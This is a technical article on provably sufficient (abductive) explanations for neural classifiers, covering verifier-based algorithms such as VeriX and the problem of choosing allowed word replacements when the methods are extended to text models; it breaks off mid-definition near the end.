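# Provably sufficient explanations for language models: extending logic-based methods from image classifiers to text

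## What is a provably sufficient explanation, and how is it found for an image classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph with the type of traffic sign it shows, or a film review as "positive" or "negative". Each input consists of features, such as the pixels of an image, the columns of a loan application or the words of a text. Most classifiers for images and text are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone why an input was assigned to its class. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such predictions. A local explanation accounts only for the model's prediction on a single input.

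The popular local methods work by sampling. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near the input, SHAP scores each feature using average outputs, and Anchors searches for a set of features that almost always preserves the class when the other features vary. These methods are fast and need no access to the model's internals, but their results are estimates and can be wrong. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, mentions an explanation of this kind that fitted both an approved loan application and a declined one.

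A provably sufficient explanation is a set of the input's features together with a proof that, if those features keep their values, no allowed change to the other features can change the predicted class. Such a set is called a sufficient subset. Researchers also call it an abductive explanation, a sufficient reason or a robust explanation.

### The definition, on a four-word review

Write v for the input, f for the classifier and S for a set of features. S is a sufficient subset if

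for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

In words, every input x that agrees with v on S gets the same class as v. This guarantee holds over a separately chosen set of replacements for the remaining features, called the allowed changes or the perturbation set. The whole input is always a sufficient subset of itself, so the goal is to find a small one.

For example, a classifier might score the review "great plot superb acting" by adding up one score per word, with a positive total meaning a positive review. "Great" and "superb" score 2 each, and "plot" and "acting" score 0, so the total is 4. Replacing "great" or "superb" can lower its score to −1 at worst, while replacing either of the other two words leaves its score at 0. If "great" stays and the other words change for the worst, the total is 2 + 0 − 1 + 0 = 1, which is still positive, so {great} is a sufficient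 subset. The same calculation shows that {superb} is also sufficient. The empty set is not, because replacing all four words can lower the total to −2.

A sufficient subset is minimal if removing any one member makes it insufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient subset has fewer members. Recent papers, including *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), use the terms subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal. In the review, {great, superb} is sufficient but not minimal, while {great} and {superb} are each minimal and smallest. A minimal subset can be larger than a smallest one, because the same prediction may have minimal subsets of different sizes.

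The definition is useful even when a model looks transparent. Marques-Silva works through a small decision tree that classifies tic-tac-toe positions using five yes-or-no features. The chosen input follows a path that tests all five. Two of its feature values are enough to determine the class, because the prediction is the same for all eight combinations of the other three, but a reader of the tree would naturally cite all five.

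### Contrastive explanations, duality and relevance

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change, with all the others fixed, can alter the output. It shows why the classifier did not choose another class, whereas a sufficient subset shows why it chose this one. In the review, changing either "great" or "superb" alone leaves a total of 1, but changing both brings it to −2, so the only contrastive explanation is {great, superb}.

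The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set of a collection shares at least one member with every set in the collection. Each minimal sufficient subset is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and each contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the minimal sufficient subsets. In the review, the minimal sufficient subsets {great} and {superb} each hit the contrastive explanation {great, superb}, which is the smallest set that hits both of them. The relation holds because a subset that misses a contrastive explanation leaves all of that explanation's features free, and changing them could alter the class. If a subset hits every contrastive explanation, the free features contain no complete contrastive explanation, so no allowed change can alter the class. Marques-Silva traces the result to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems, where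 the same relation holds between conflicts and repairs.

Duality gives a way to find a smallest sufficient subset. The search starts with the empty set and checks whether it suffices for the review. It does not, because changing "great" and "superb" can flip the class. The search records {great, superb} and then proposes a smallest set that shares at least one word with every set recorded so far, such as {great}. This set suffices, and no smaller set does. On real models, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features.

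It also defines precisely what it means for a feature to matter. A feature is relevant if at least one minimal sufficient subset contains it, and necessary if all of them do. "Great" and "superb" are relevant but not necessary, while "plot" and "acting" are irrelevant. By duality, a feature is relevant exactly when some contrastive explanation contains it, and necessary exactly when changing it alone can alter the class. Both properties depend on which changes are allowed. If a replacement could lower the score of "great" to −3, {superb} would no longer suffice (2 − 3 = −1). The only minimal sufficient subset would then be {great}, so "superb" would become irrelevant even though its own score had not changed.

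Feature scores can disagree with relevance in this sense. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) constructs a regression tree with three features in which fixing the first determines the output and the other two are irrelevant. The exact SHAP scores are 0 for the first feature, −0.0625 for the second and −0.25 for the third. Marques-Silva concludes that such scores mislead people. SHAP measures average effects, in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. Because the example was built to produce the disagreement, it doesn't show how often scores and relevance disagree on ordinary models.

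A prediction may have more than one sufficient subset, so a single subset isn't necessarily the only reason for it. An explanation that lists only "superb" is correct, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignored "great".

### From prime implicants to distance limits

The idea came to machine learning from logic. A prime implicant of a true-or-false formula is a minimal set of variable settings that makes the formula true whatever the other variables are. In 2018, Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche used prime implicants to explain Bayesian network classifiers. They first compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, which can grow exponentially large. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided this step by translating the model into constraints and using an automated solver to check, one query at a time,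 whether a candidate subset of features guarantees the prediction. The two papers' definitions of an explanation are equivalent for classifiers with two classes and yes-or-no features.

For neural networks, the translation relies on how the ReLU, the most common building block, works. It passes a positive number through unchanged (the ReLU is "on") and turns a negative one into zero (it is "off"). Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function, and linear constraints are easy to solve. But the solver has to search over the on-off patterns, and n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ of them.

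The method worked well on tabular data. With 9 to 32 features and one hidden layer of at most 20 neurons, Ignatiev and colleagues usually found a minimal subset in under a second. The smallest possible subsets were only slightly smaller, averaging 3.46 features against 4.56 for a data set of 16 congressional votes, and 4.86 against 5.15 for one with nine medical measurements. They took far longer to find, and the search did not finish within the half-hour limit for three of the data sets.

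Images were harder to explain. The test case was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the networks had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and only had to tell two digits apart. Finding a minimal subset took about 53 seconds, and the subset contained on average 64% of the pixels. The search for a smallest subset never finished within an hour. A subset of about 500 pixels explains little, and it is this large partly because the guarantee covers the whole input space. Every pixel outside the subset may take any value, so the subset must guarantee the prediction even when the other pixels form static that no scanner would produce.

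Later work therefore limits how far the other features may move. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define a distance-restricted version by adding one condition:

for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, and x lies within distance ε of v, then f(x) = f(v).

For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 5% means that each free pixel may get brighter or darker by at most 5% of the full range. Huang and Marques-Silva give a small example in which limiting the distance shortens the explanation. A classifier outputs 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Over the whole space, all three features must be fixed, since a huge x₂ or x₃ breaks the second condition. If the total change may not exceed 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can then reach at most 3, while 4x₁ is 4. Duality still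 holds when the distance is limited.

The added condition also turns the check for sufficiency into a search for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that get a different class. Engineers had spent years building tools to find such examples or prove that none exist. A subset of features is sufficient within distance ε if holding those features fixed leaves no adversarial example within ε, so any robustness tool that lets its user fix some of the inputs can check it. Huang and Marques-Silva used one such tool, Marabou, to explain aircraft-collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLUs, compared with about 20 for methods that cover the whole space. Those networks have only five input features, so the method had scaled to larger networks but not yet to larger inputs.

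### The deletion algorithm

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) took the idea of bounded changes from earlier work on text classifiers and applied the distance-restricted definition to images. Its system, VeriX, relies on a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays the same for every input in a given set. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it can also settle every claim. Most verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the bound is positive, the prediction holds throughout the set.

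VeriX starts with every feature fixed at its original value and goes through the features one at a time. At each step, it lets the current feature vary along with those already freed, and the verifier checks whether the class can change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, an allowed change that alters the class, VeriX fixes the feature again and adds it to the subset.

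Wu and colleagues illustrate this with nine features. The verifier finds that feature 1 can be freed, then 1 and 2 together, then 1, 2 and 3. Freeing feature 4 as well produces a counterexample, so 4 joins the subset and stays fixed. The same happens with feature 5. The verifier then finds that 6 and 7 can be freed, finds a counterexample for 8, and finds that 9 can be freed. After nine calls, the result is the subset {4, 5, 8}, with one counterexample for each member. Each counterexample is an altered image that shows what fixing that feature prevents.

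One pass is enough to make the result minimal. Suppose VeriX kept feature 4 because the verifier found a counterexample that changed only feature 4 and features that were already free. VeriX never fixes a freed feature again, so the same counterexample still rules out removing feature 4 at the end of the pass. The same argument applies to every other feature in the subset. Marques-Silva's 2022 tutorial calls the underlying property monotonicity, which means that adding features to a sufficient subset keeps it sufficient, and removing features from an insufficient one leaves it insufficient. Checking that no single feature can be removed therefore rules out every smaller subset of the result.

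The order in which the algorithm tests the features affects which minimal subset it returns. In the toy review, working from left to right, it frees "great" (worst total 1) and "plot" (still 1), keeps "superb" because freeing it gives a counterexample (−2), and frees "acting", so it returns {superb}. Working from right to left, it returns {great}. Ignatiev and colleagues saw the same effect in images of digits. When they removed pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the remaining subset was the bottom part of the digit, which is logically correct but tells a person very little. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, gave explanations that looked more like reasons.

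VeriX orders the pixels with a quick sensitivity test. It alters each pixel alone, by setting it to zero or reversing its brightness, and measures how much the network's confidence in the class falls. It then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first, leaving those most likely to matter until many others are already free. This heuristic is meant to produce a small subset, but it does not guarantee a smallest one.

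### What VeriX found on images

The networks in the main experiments were small. For MNIST, Wu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs each, which classified 92% of test digits correctly. For GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, they used ten types of sign and images of 32 × 32 pixels (1,024 in total). That network had two small convolutional layers, which slide the same few filters across the image, followed by a layer of 20 ReLUs, and its accuracy was 94%. Each pixel was allowed to change by up to 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs. They ran VeriX with a complete verifier, limited to 300 seconds per call, and with an incomplete one. The averages per image were as follows.

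| Order of pixels, verifier | Digits: pixels kept (of 784) | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels kept (of 1,024) | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sensitivity, complete | 181 | 175 | 357 | 854 |
| Random, complete | 294 | 157 | 384 | 814 |
| By sensitivity, incomplete | 331 | 106 | 385 | 858 |
| Random, incomplete | 467 | 100 | 400 | 816 |

On digits the choice of order alone removes more than a third of the pixels from the explanation. On signs it matters much less.

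For a handwritten "2", the subset included the white strokes and also scattered dark background pixels. The network's prediction depends on some of those background pixels being dark, because white ones there would make the digit look like a "0" or a "3". A method that highlights prominent regions would leave the background out. For several traffic signs, the subset lay inside the sign and left out the surroundings.

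Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors, which took 13 seconds per digit and kept 495 pixels. They took 100 Anchors explanations each for digits and signs, and replaced the rest of the image with parts of other images a thousand times for each explanation. The predicted class stayed the same every time for only 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the sign explanations. The paper reports 100% for VeriX, but the comparison is uneven because Anchors was tested on entirely new backgrounds, while the VeriX guarantee covers only pixel changes of at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, 0.5% is about one step. The proof for a traffic sign therefore shows that the class stays the same if 357 pixels are fixed and every other pixel changes by at most about one step, but not that those 357 pixels would be enough to identify the sign on a different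 street.

The meaning of the result therefore depends heavily on the choice of ε. If ε is too small, the network is robust to every allowed change and the sufficient subset is empty, as happened for one "0" at 1%. If ε is large, almost every pixel has to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues suggest showing how the subset shrinks as ε falls from 100% to 5%, and letting the user choose.

### Incomplete verifiers and larger networks

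Finding an explanation takes one verifier call per feature. For ReLU networks, each call solves an NP-complete problem, which can take exponential time with every known method. With changes of 3%, a complete verifier needed under three minutes per digit for a network with 20 hidden ReLUs and 83 minutes for a small convolutional network.

VeriX can handle larger networks by using an incomplete verifier. The incomplete rows of the table use bound propagation, which computes upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. This method is fast and sound, but its bounds are loose, so it often fails to prove a true claim. VeriX then keeps the feature, as it would if a counterexample existed. The final subset is still sufficient, because each freed feature was justified by a valid proof, but it may no longer be minimal. On digits, it grew from 181 to 331 pixels. With this verifier, Wu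 and colleagues could explain a digit network with about 51,000 ReLUs in half an hour per image and a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 in nearly two and a half hours.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports a severe case of this problem. The standard procedure was run on a network of 230,000 ReLUs with a limit of 60 seconds per call. For MNIST digits, it took about four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it took seven hours. The verifier found no counterexamples in either case, so every pixel in the subset was kept because a call timed out, and none had been shown to matter. These averages cover only three images each, but an experiment with ten images and 25,000 ReLUs had the same outcome.

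Their remedy is to report separately the pixels that the verifier has cleared, those with a counterexample, and those it could not settle. They leave the unsettled pixels free while they look for counterexamples at later ones. The digit explanations stayed about the same size, but 207 of the 457 pixels now had a counterexample, and the time fell to about 75 minutes. This seems a real improvement for readers of such explanations, because the plain procedure does not distinguish a pixel that matters from one that the verifier could not settle.

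### Where progress has come from

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, says that the first experiments on neural networks with guarantees over the whole input space date from 2019, and that there have been "no observable improvements since then". Progress has instead come in distance-restricted explanations. Having co-written both the 2019 experiments and the paper that formalised the distance limit, Marques-Silva is well informed but also has a stake in the distance-restricted approach. The figures still support the judgement. Guarantees over the whole space have reached networks of about 20 ReLUs, while those with a distance limit have gone from 300 ReLUs to 100,000 and then 230,000.

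*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026) still use the older, whole-space definition, in which every free feature can take any value in its range, and try to make the solver's task easier. *FAME* (2026) reports the first distance-restricted explanations for a ResNet, a much deeper type of image network, on CIFAR-10.

The large numbers are somewhat less impressive than they seem, because at that scale the verifier is incomplete in practice and the subsets are not known to be minimal. The network with 230,000 ReLUs was also specially trained to make robustness easier to prove, unlike most deployed networks.

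### Tokens, embeddings and attention

Text, unlike an image, reaches a neural network as a sequence of tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of common words, word fragments and punctuation marks, usually with tens of thousands of entries or more. A common word such as "great" is normally one token, while a rarer word may be several. The features of a text can therefore be its words or its tokens, and we have to specify which ones a guarantee refers to.

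The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers learned in training, and adds information about the token's position. The rest of the network works only with these vectors. Swapping "great" for "dull" replaces one whole vector with another, and text has no counterpart to making a pixel 5% brighter. One can still draw a ball of radius ε around an embedding, as with pixels, but almost none of the points inside it correspond to a word.

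Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Each layer has two main parts. One is an ordinary small network that processes the vector at each position separately. The other is attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at each position i, attention computes three new vectors by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value uᵢ. The score between positions i and j is the product of the query at i and the key at j, divided by a constant:

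sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the key. A function called softmax turns the scores at position i into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).

The output at position i is the weighted sum aᵢ₁u₁ + … + aᵢₙuₙ. The layer adds this to the vector already at that position, and layer normalisation rescales the numbers to a standard spread. Real models run many such attention units, called heads, in parallel.

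A text classifier computes one score per class from the last layer's vector at one chosen position or from the average of that layer's vectors over all positions. A text generator computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

In the toy review, each word contributed its own score, so four additions were enough to find the worst case. In a transformer, replacing "great" changes the key and value at its position. The new value feeds into every position that attends to it, and the new key also shifts the attention weights on all the other words. How much harm a replacement for "great" can do therefore depends on which words are in the positions of "plot", "superb" and "acting".

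## Which changes to the left-out words must the explanation withstand?

Words, unlike pixels, cannot change by degrees. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the main obstacles to robustness guarantees for text. There is no natural measure of how far a changed text is from the original, because words have no numerical relation to one another.

Anyone who wants a sufficient subset of a text therefore has to decide first what the other words may turn into. Let B(w) be the set of allowed replacements for the word w, including w itself. A set of words S is then sufficient if

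for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, and xᵢ is in B(vᵢ) for every other i, then f(x) = f(v).

The options for B range from a tiny ball around the word's embedding to every token in the vocabulary. When one option contains another, a subset that suffices for the larger also suffices for the smaller, though it may include more words than the smaller one requires.

### Balls, boxes and hulls

The ball copies the definition for images most directly. B(w) contains every vector within distance ε of the embedding of w, and existing verifiers can handle it without modification. But if ε is smaller than the distance to the nearest other word, the only word in the ball is w, and the proof covers no changed text.

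A larger ε can instead make every word necessary. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) give the example of the film review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings". At ε = 0.1, its only sufficient subset is already the whole review, so moving the vector of any single word by at most 0.1, even that of "of", can change the predicted class. The vector that changes the class may not correspond to any real word. It is also hard to judge whether 0.1 is a large change, because the scale of an embedding depends on training. La Malfa and colleagues found a number of neighbouring words easier to interpret and tune than a radius.

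Their second option uses that number, k. They take the k words whose embeddings are closest to w and draw the smallest box around those embeddings, bounded by the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. A proof for this box covers every combination of the k words at the free positions, as well as a great many points that don't correspond to any word.

The convex hull fits more tightly around the same words because it contains only weighted averages of their embeddings. Suppose three words have the embeddings (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their hull is a triangle, while their box is a square with twice the area. The box includes the corner (2, 2), which is not close to any of the three words. The difference grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With one word at the origin and one on each axis, the hull fills 1/m! of the box in m dimensions, which is half in two dimensions and 1/120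 in five.

The hull's precision requires much more computation, however. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that constructing the hull of p points in m dimensions takes on the order of p^(m/2) steps. For 16 points in 30 dimensions that is about 10¹⁸ steps, and real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more. The box needs only the minimum and maximum in each dimension, and every verifier supports it.

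Even the hull consists almost entirely of points that are not words, such as the midpoint between "great" and "fine". A proof for the hull or the box still holds for the words inside it, but these extra points affect which words stay in the explanation. When VeriX kept a pixel because of a counterexample, it could show the altered image. With a box, the counterexample may be a vector that no text produces, so a word can stay in the explanation even though no real replacement for it would change the class.

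Closeness in an embedding is also a poor guide to meaning. La Malfa and colleagues trained their embeddings on the sentiment task, which moves words that indicate the same class closer together. The neighbours of "superb" are then likely to be other words of praise, whether or not they mean the same thing, so the box around "superb" mostly covers replacements that affect the classifier in a similar way.

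### The embedding gap

The embedding gap is the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is supposed to represent. Casadio and colleagues measured it on two sets of short queries, one mixing questions that ask a chatbot whether it is a machine with other queries, and the other mixing medical and non-medical questions. They represented each query by 30 numbers derived from a sentence embedding and trained a small network to recognise the machine questions or the medical ones. The regions in this study surround whole sentences and hold no words fixed, but the same trade-off applies equally to regions around single words.

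For each kind of region, they measured the share of regions in which a verifier could prove that the class never changes. They also generated new variants of the queries, with typing errors, repeated or missing words, changed tenses and, for the medical set, rephrasings, and counted how many fell inside at least one region. The figures below come from ERAN, an incomplete verifier.

| Region around each query | Machine questions: regions proved | Machine questions: variants inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: variants inside |
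|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around the query and its variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless, because they contain only ten of the 11,209 medical variants. The larger cubes have 10³⁰ times the volume and contain a fair share of the variants, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about them. If we measured only how easily the cubes can be verified, ε = 0.005 would look like an excellent choice.

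Drawing a box around a query and several of its actual variants works better. On the medical questions, these boxes contained about as many new variants as the larger cubes, and the verifier proved ten times as many boxes as larger cubes. The comparison favours the boxes somewhat, because Casadio and colleagues generated the boxes and the test variants with overlapping methods.

Some of the failures are due to the verifier rather than the network. Using Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the proved share of the larger medical cubes from 5% to 38%, and of the medical boxes from 50% to 62%. Training the network against the worst points in such boxes raised the proved share of the medical boxes to 82%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The same kind of training raised the proved share for the machine questions from 12% to 45%.

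Casadio and colleagues also tried zonotopes, shapes between the box and the hull that still take little computation to construct. On the retrained medical network, a verifier that supports both shapes proved 56% of the zonotopes and 29% of the boxes. The strongest verifier in the comparison does not support zonotopes but proved 88% of the boxes, so the quality of the verifier mattered more here than the shape.

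None of this ensures that the sentences in a region mean the same thing. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open chatbot, to rephrase a message in which a user said they liked chatting to humans and asked whether the chatbot was one. Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If a verified region contains both sentences, the network provably classifies them the same way, so it must be wrong about one of them. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error. Nobody can rule it out by inspection, because an embedding cannot be run backwards to list the sentences in a region.

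### Lists of substitutes

Listing the allowed substitutes for each word excludes points in embedding space that don't correspond to any word. For the toy review, B("superb") might be {superb, excellent, brilliant}. The guarantee then covers a specific set of texts, and every counterexample is a readable text.

The set is finite but can still be enormous. If 20 words are free and each can stay or be replaced by one of 15 substitutes, there are 16²⁰ possible texts, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A computer that classified a million texts per second would need about 38 billion years to check them all. The toy classifier would need only 20 × 16 = 320 look-ups, one for each option at each position, but a transformer's options can't be checked separately because the positions interact. Verifiers therefore usually enclose the list in a box or a similar shape. This brings back points that are not words, but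 a successful proof still covers every text on the list.

A list of substitutes can also contain unsuitable words. "Storyline" and "conspiracy" are both synonyms of "plot", but only "storyline" makes sense in a film review. Substitutes that fit individually may still clash with one another or make the sentence ungrammatical. Casadio and colleagues mention data for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where changing "good" to "best" can change the correct answer.

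Two people rated 290 pairs of original and altered queries to check how often an altered sentence keeps its correct label. They judged that 70% to 88% of Vicuna's rephrasings kept their label, depending on the rater and the data set. For simple edits such as typing errors and repeated words, the range was 85% to 98%. These figures are rough because the raters agreed poorly on which sentences had kept their label. The figures also don't cover synonyms from a list, which may keep the label more or less often.

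In one of the failures, the decisive change was a single pronoun. A user asked about a computer with emotions, "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" In the rephrased version, the question was whether that made "it" a machine or a person. Both raters found the two sentences close in meaning, but with "it" in place of "you", the question is no longer about the chatbot.

Such errors are especially damaging to a guarantee over all combinations. If each of 20 substitutes independently had a 95% chance of preserving the meaning, all 20 would preserve it only 36% of the time. The verifier searches for the worst combination, so it will tend to find texts in which the substitutes changed the meaning.

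Lists of substitutes, like the regions described above, keep every word in its place. Zhang and colleagues distinguish substituting, reordering, inserting and deleting words as four ways to alter a text. They cite an attack that only reorders neighbouring words and lowers the accuracy of BERT, a widely used transformer for classifying text, by an average of 15.4%. A proof that {great} suffices under substitution doesn't cover a review in which somebody inserts "not" before "great". *Text-CRS* offers guarantees for all four operations by classifying many randomly altered copies of a text and taking the most frequent answer, so its guarantee applies to that vote and not to the original classifier.

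### Any token at all

The strictest option lets each free position hold any token in the vocabulary. No one has to judge which words are similar, and the guarantee covers everything that could appear in those positions, including nonsense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 free positions allow about 10⁹⁴ texts.

La Malfa and colleagues expect the whole text to be the only sufficient subset in most such cases. One reason is that the classifier may react unpredictably to nonsense, but even a perfect classifier would often give the same result. If only "great" is fixed, the words around it can become "hardly" or "until the dreadful ending", which would change any competent reader's verdict. A large sufficient subset may therefore mean that the classifier uses context correctly. Allowing any replacement is also the right option when an attacker controls the free words, because the attacker's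 text doesn't have to be good English.

### Masks, deletions and infills

A test that needs much less computation replaces each free word with the same neutral filler. For transformers such as BERT, the usual filler is the mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word during the model's initial training. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, call a subset that preserves the prediction in this test a baseline sufficient reason. Checking whether a given subset qualifies takes one run of the model, but they prove that finding a smallest one is still NP-complete.

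The result covers only one altered text. It also lacks the monotonicity that the deletion algorithm relies on, because fixing another word produces a different text. Suppose a classifier labels "not bad" and "[MASK] [MASK]" as positive but "[MASK] bad" as negative. The empty set then passes the test, {bad} fails it, and {not, bad} passes again, so a single pass of deletions no longer guarantees a minimal result.

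Deleting the words is similar, except that the remaining words move closer together and may form a new sentence. For example, removing "not" from "not bad" leaves a valid text with the opposite meaning. Some methods keep each removed word's position but set its embedding to zero, a vector that normally belongs to no word.

A language model can instead fill the gaps with words that fit the context. The resulting texts are fluent, but the guarantee usually becomes probabilistic. Bassan and colleagues define a probabilistic sufficient reason as a subset of features that preserves the prediction with probability at least 1 − δ when the other features are drawn from a chosen distribution. The explanation then also depends on which language model fills the gaps. If "superb" is removed from "great plot, superb acting", a language model will probably insert another word of praise. The classifier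 may then appear not to need "superb" only because a similar word has replaced it.

Rare replacements can also go unnoticed. La Malfa and colleagues found that Anchors explanations built from such infills had an average precision of 0.996 on film reviews, but only 12.5% of them were sufficient over a box of 15 nearest words. Some of the rest may fail only at points in the box that are not words, so the share that fails on readable text could be lower.

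### Inputs unlike the training data

A review with most of its words masked is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution, and many have objected to explanations that depend on the model's response to them. In an earlier version of the objection, Hooker and colleagues argued that one cannot tell whether a model does worse because information is missing or because the input is strange.

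In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this argument too weak. They reply that when a single trained model's prediction changes after features are replaced, the replacement is unambiguously the cause, and that a model trained on such altered inputs would be a different model.

Their own objection concerns people's expectation that an explanation will show how the model came to use certain features as evidence. They imagine a BERT model that learned to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the word always produces the same input, a single mask token, which was not among the dictionary examples. The model's response to that input depends largely on its pretraining and its random initial weights. Any explanation that compares a word with the mask includes this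 arbitrary response, which readers will take as information about what the model learned.

A model's erratic response to fragments of text can make explanations look better than they are. Hase and colleagues searched for small sets of words that kept BERT confident in its answer when they hid all the others. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, trying random subsets was enough to find sets that left the model about 1.5 percentage points more confident than the full text did. When they also trained BERT on partly hidden texts and repeated the search, the best sets lowered its confidence by about 15 points. Much of the apparent sufficiency had come from the first model's erratic response.

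As a remedy, they also train the model on a copy of each training text that keeps between 5% and 50% of the tokens, with the same label. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six data sets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of models without this training. Using the mask token and making the attention layers ignore a position reduced accuracy the least. Setting embeddings to zero was up to 10 points worse, and averaging over a language model's infills was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. The result for infills is surprising because they produce the most natural text. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how unfamiliar the input is, but a fluent infill can also introduce a new opinion, in which case the model would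 be right to change its answer.

Only those who can retrain the model can use this remedy, and the resulting explanations apply to the retrained version, which is a different model by the logic of their own reply to the earlier objection. Bassan and colleagues add that random hiding does not specify which words to remove or how many, and may remove the ones that matter. A text reduced to 5% of its tokens often contains no evidence for its label, so the model learns to guess. Their alternative also requires a new model. They train it to output a sufficient subset along with each prediction, and show it inputs in which only that subset keeps its values.

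A proof over a set of allowed changes remains true even if the set includes unfamiliar texts, because the proof covers those as well as the ordinary ones. But an unfamiliar text may be the only counterexample that keeps a word in the subset, which makes the subset larger than ordinary texts would require. In a test with masks, unfamiliar inputs can also make an insufficient subset appear sufficient.

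### Synonyms leave the meaning in place

Synonym lists seem to avoid most of these problems, since they consist of real words and are meant to leave the correct label unchanged. They come from robustness research, where a classifier should not change its answer when someone replaces "superb" with "excellent".

If a left-out word can only be replaced by a synonym, its meaning stays in the text and the classifier can still use it. The proof then establishes only that the exact wording of the left-out words doesn't affect the prediction, not that the classifier ignored them. In the toy review, suppose the weakest synonym for "great" is "fine" and the weakest for "superb" is "good", each with a score of 1. Replacing both gives a total of 2, which is still positive, so the empty set is sufficient even though the prediction depends entirely on those two words.

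The better a model handles paraphrases, the less we learn from an explanation that only has to withstand synonym swaps. For images, Wu and colleagues recommend a larger ε when the explanation is empty, but a synonym list has no ε and can only be enlarged by adding words that aren't synonyms.

If "superb" can be replaced with "terrible", however, the correct label may change too. A robustness test would then count a correct answer as an error. The change is acceptable for an explanation, because the aim is to find out what the prediction depends on, and a correct change of class is evidence of that. Robustness tests and explanations therefore need different sets of replacements.

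| Allowed replacements for a left-out word | Question answered |
|---|---|
| Ball around the embedding | Is the prediction stable under small numerical changes to the word's vector? |
| Box or hull around nearby words | Can any of these words, or any point between them, change the class? |
| Listed synonyms | Does the choice of wording matter? |
| Listed words with other meanings | Does the prediction depend on what the word means? |
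| Mask or deletion | Does the class survive in this one text, without the word? |
| Language model's infills | Does the class usually survive when something plausible takes the word's place? |
| Any token | Can anyone who controls these positions change the class? |

Some replacements change the meaning of a text without changing its correct label. For example, the name of a film's director should not affect whether a review counts as positive. La Malfa and colleagues use this to define a decision as biased if changing only such protected words, within the allowed set, can change the class. If the set consists of other names, the test avoids both difficulties, because the original name disappears and any change of class is an error. This does not work for words such as "superb", because their meaning determines the correct label.

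In the toy review, the smallest sufficient subset depends on which replacements are allowed, even though the classifier and its prediction stay the same. The subset is empty with synonyms, and it is {great} or {superb} with the original replacements. If every position may hold any token and one token in the vocabulary scores −5, replacing any one word with that token brings the total to −1 or lower, so the subset must contain all four words.

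## How were guaranteed explanations first computed for text classifiers?

Once someone has chosen the allowed replacements, finding a sufficient subset of a text is a search problem. In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues published what they believed to be the first method that solves this problem for text and guarantees the result. They applied it to small networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative, and allowed word embeddings to change within a surrounding ball or box.

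### The cheapest sufficient subset

The method returns what they call an optimal robust explanation. "Robust" means that the subset is sufficient, and "optimal" means that no other sufficient subset costs less. The user gives every word w a positive cost c(w), and the method looks for the subset S that

minimises the sum of c(vᵢ) over all i in S, subject to f(x) = f(v) for every allowed x that agrees with v on S.

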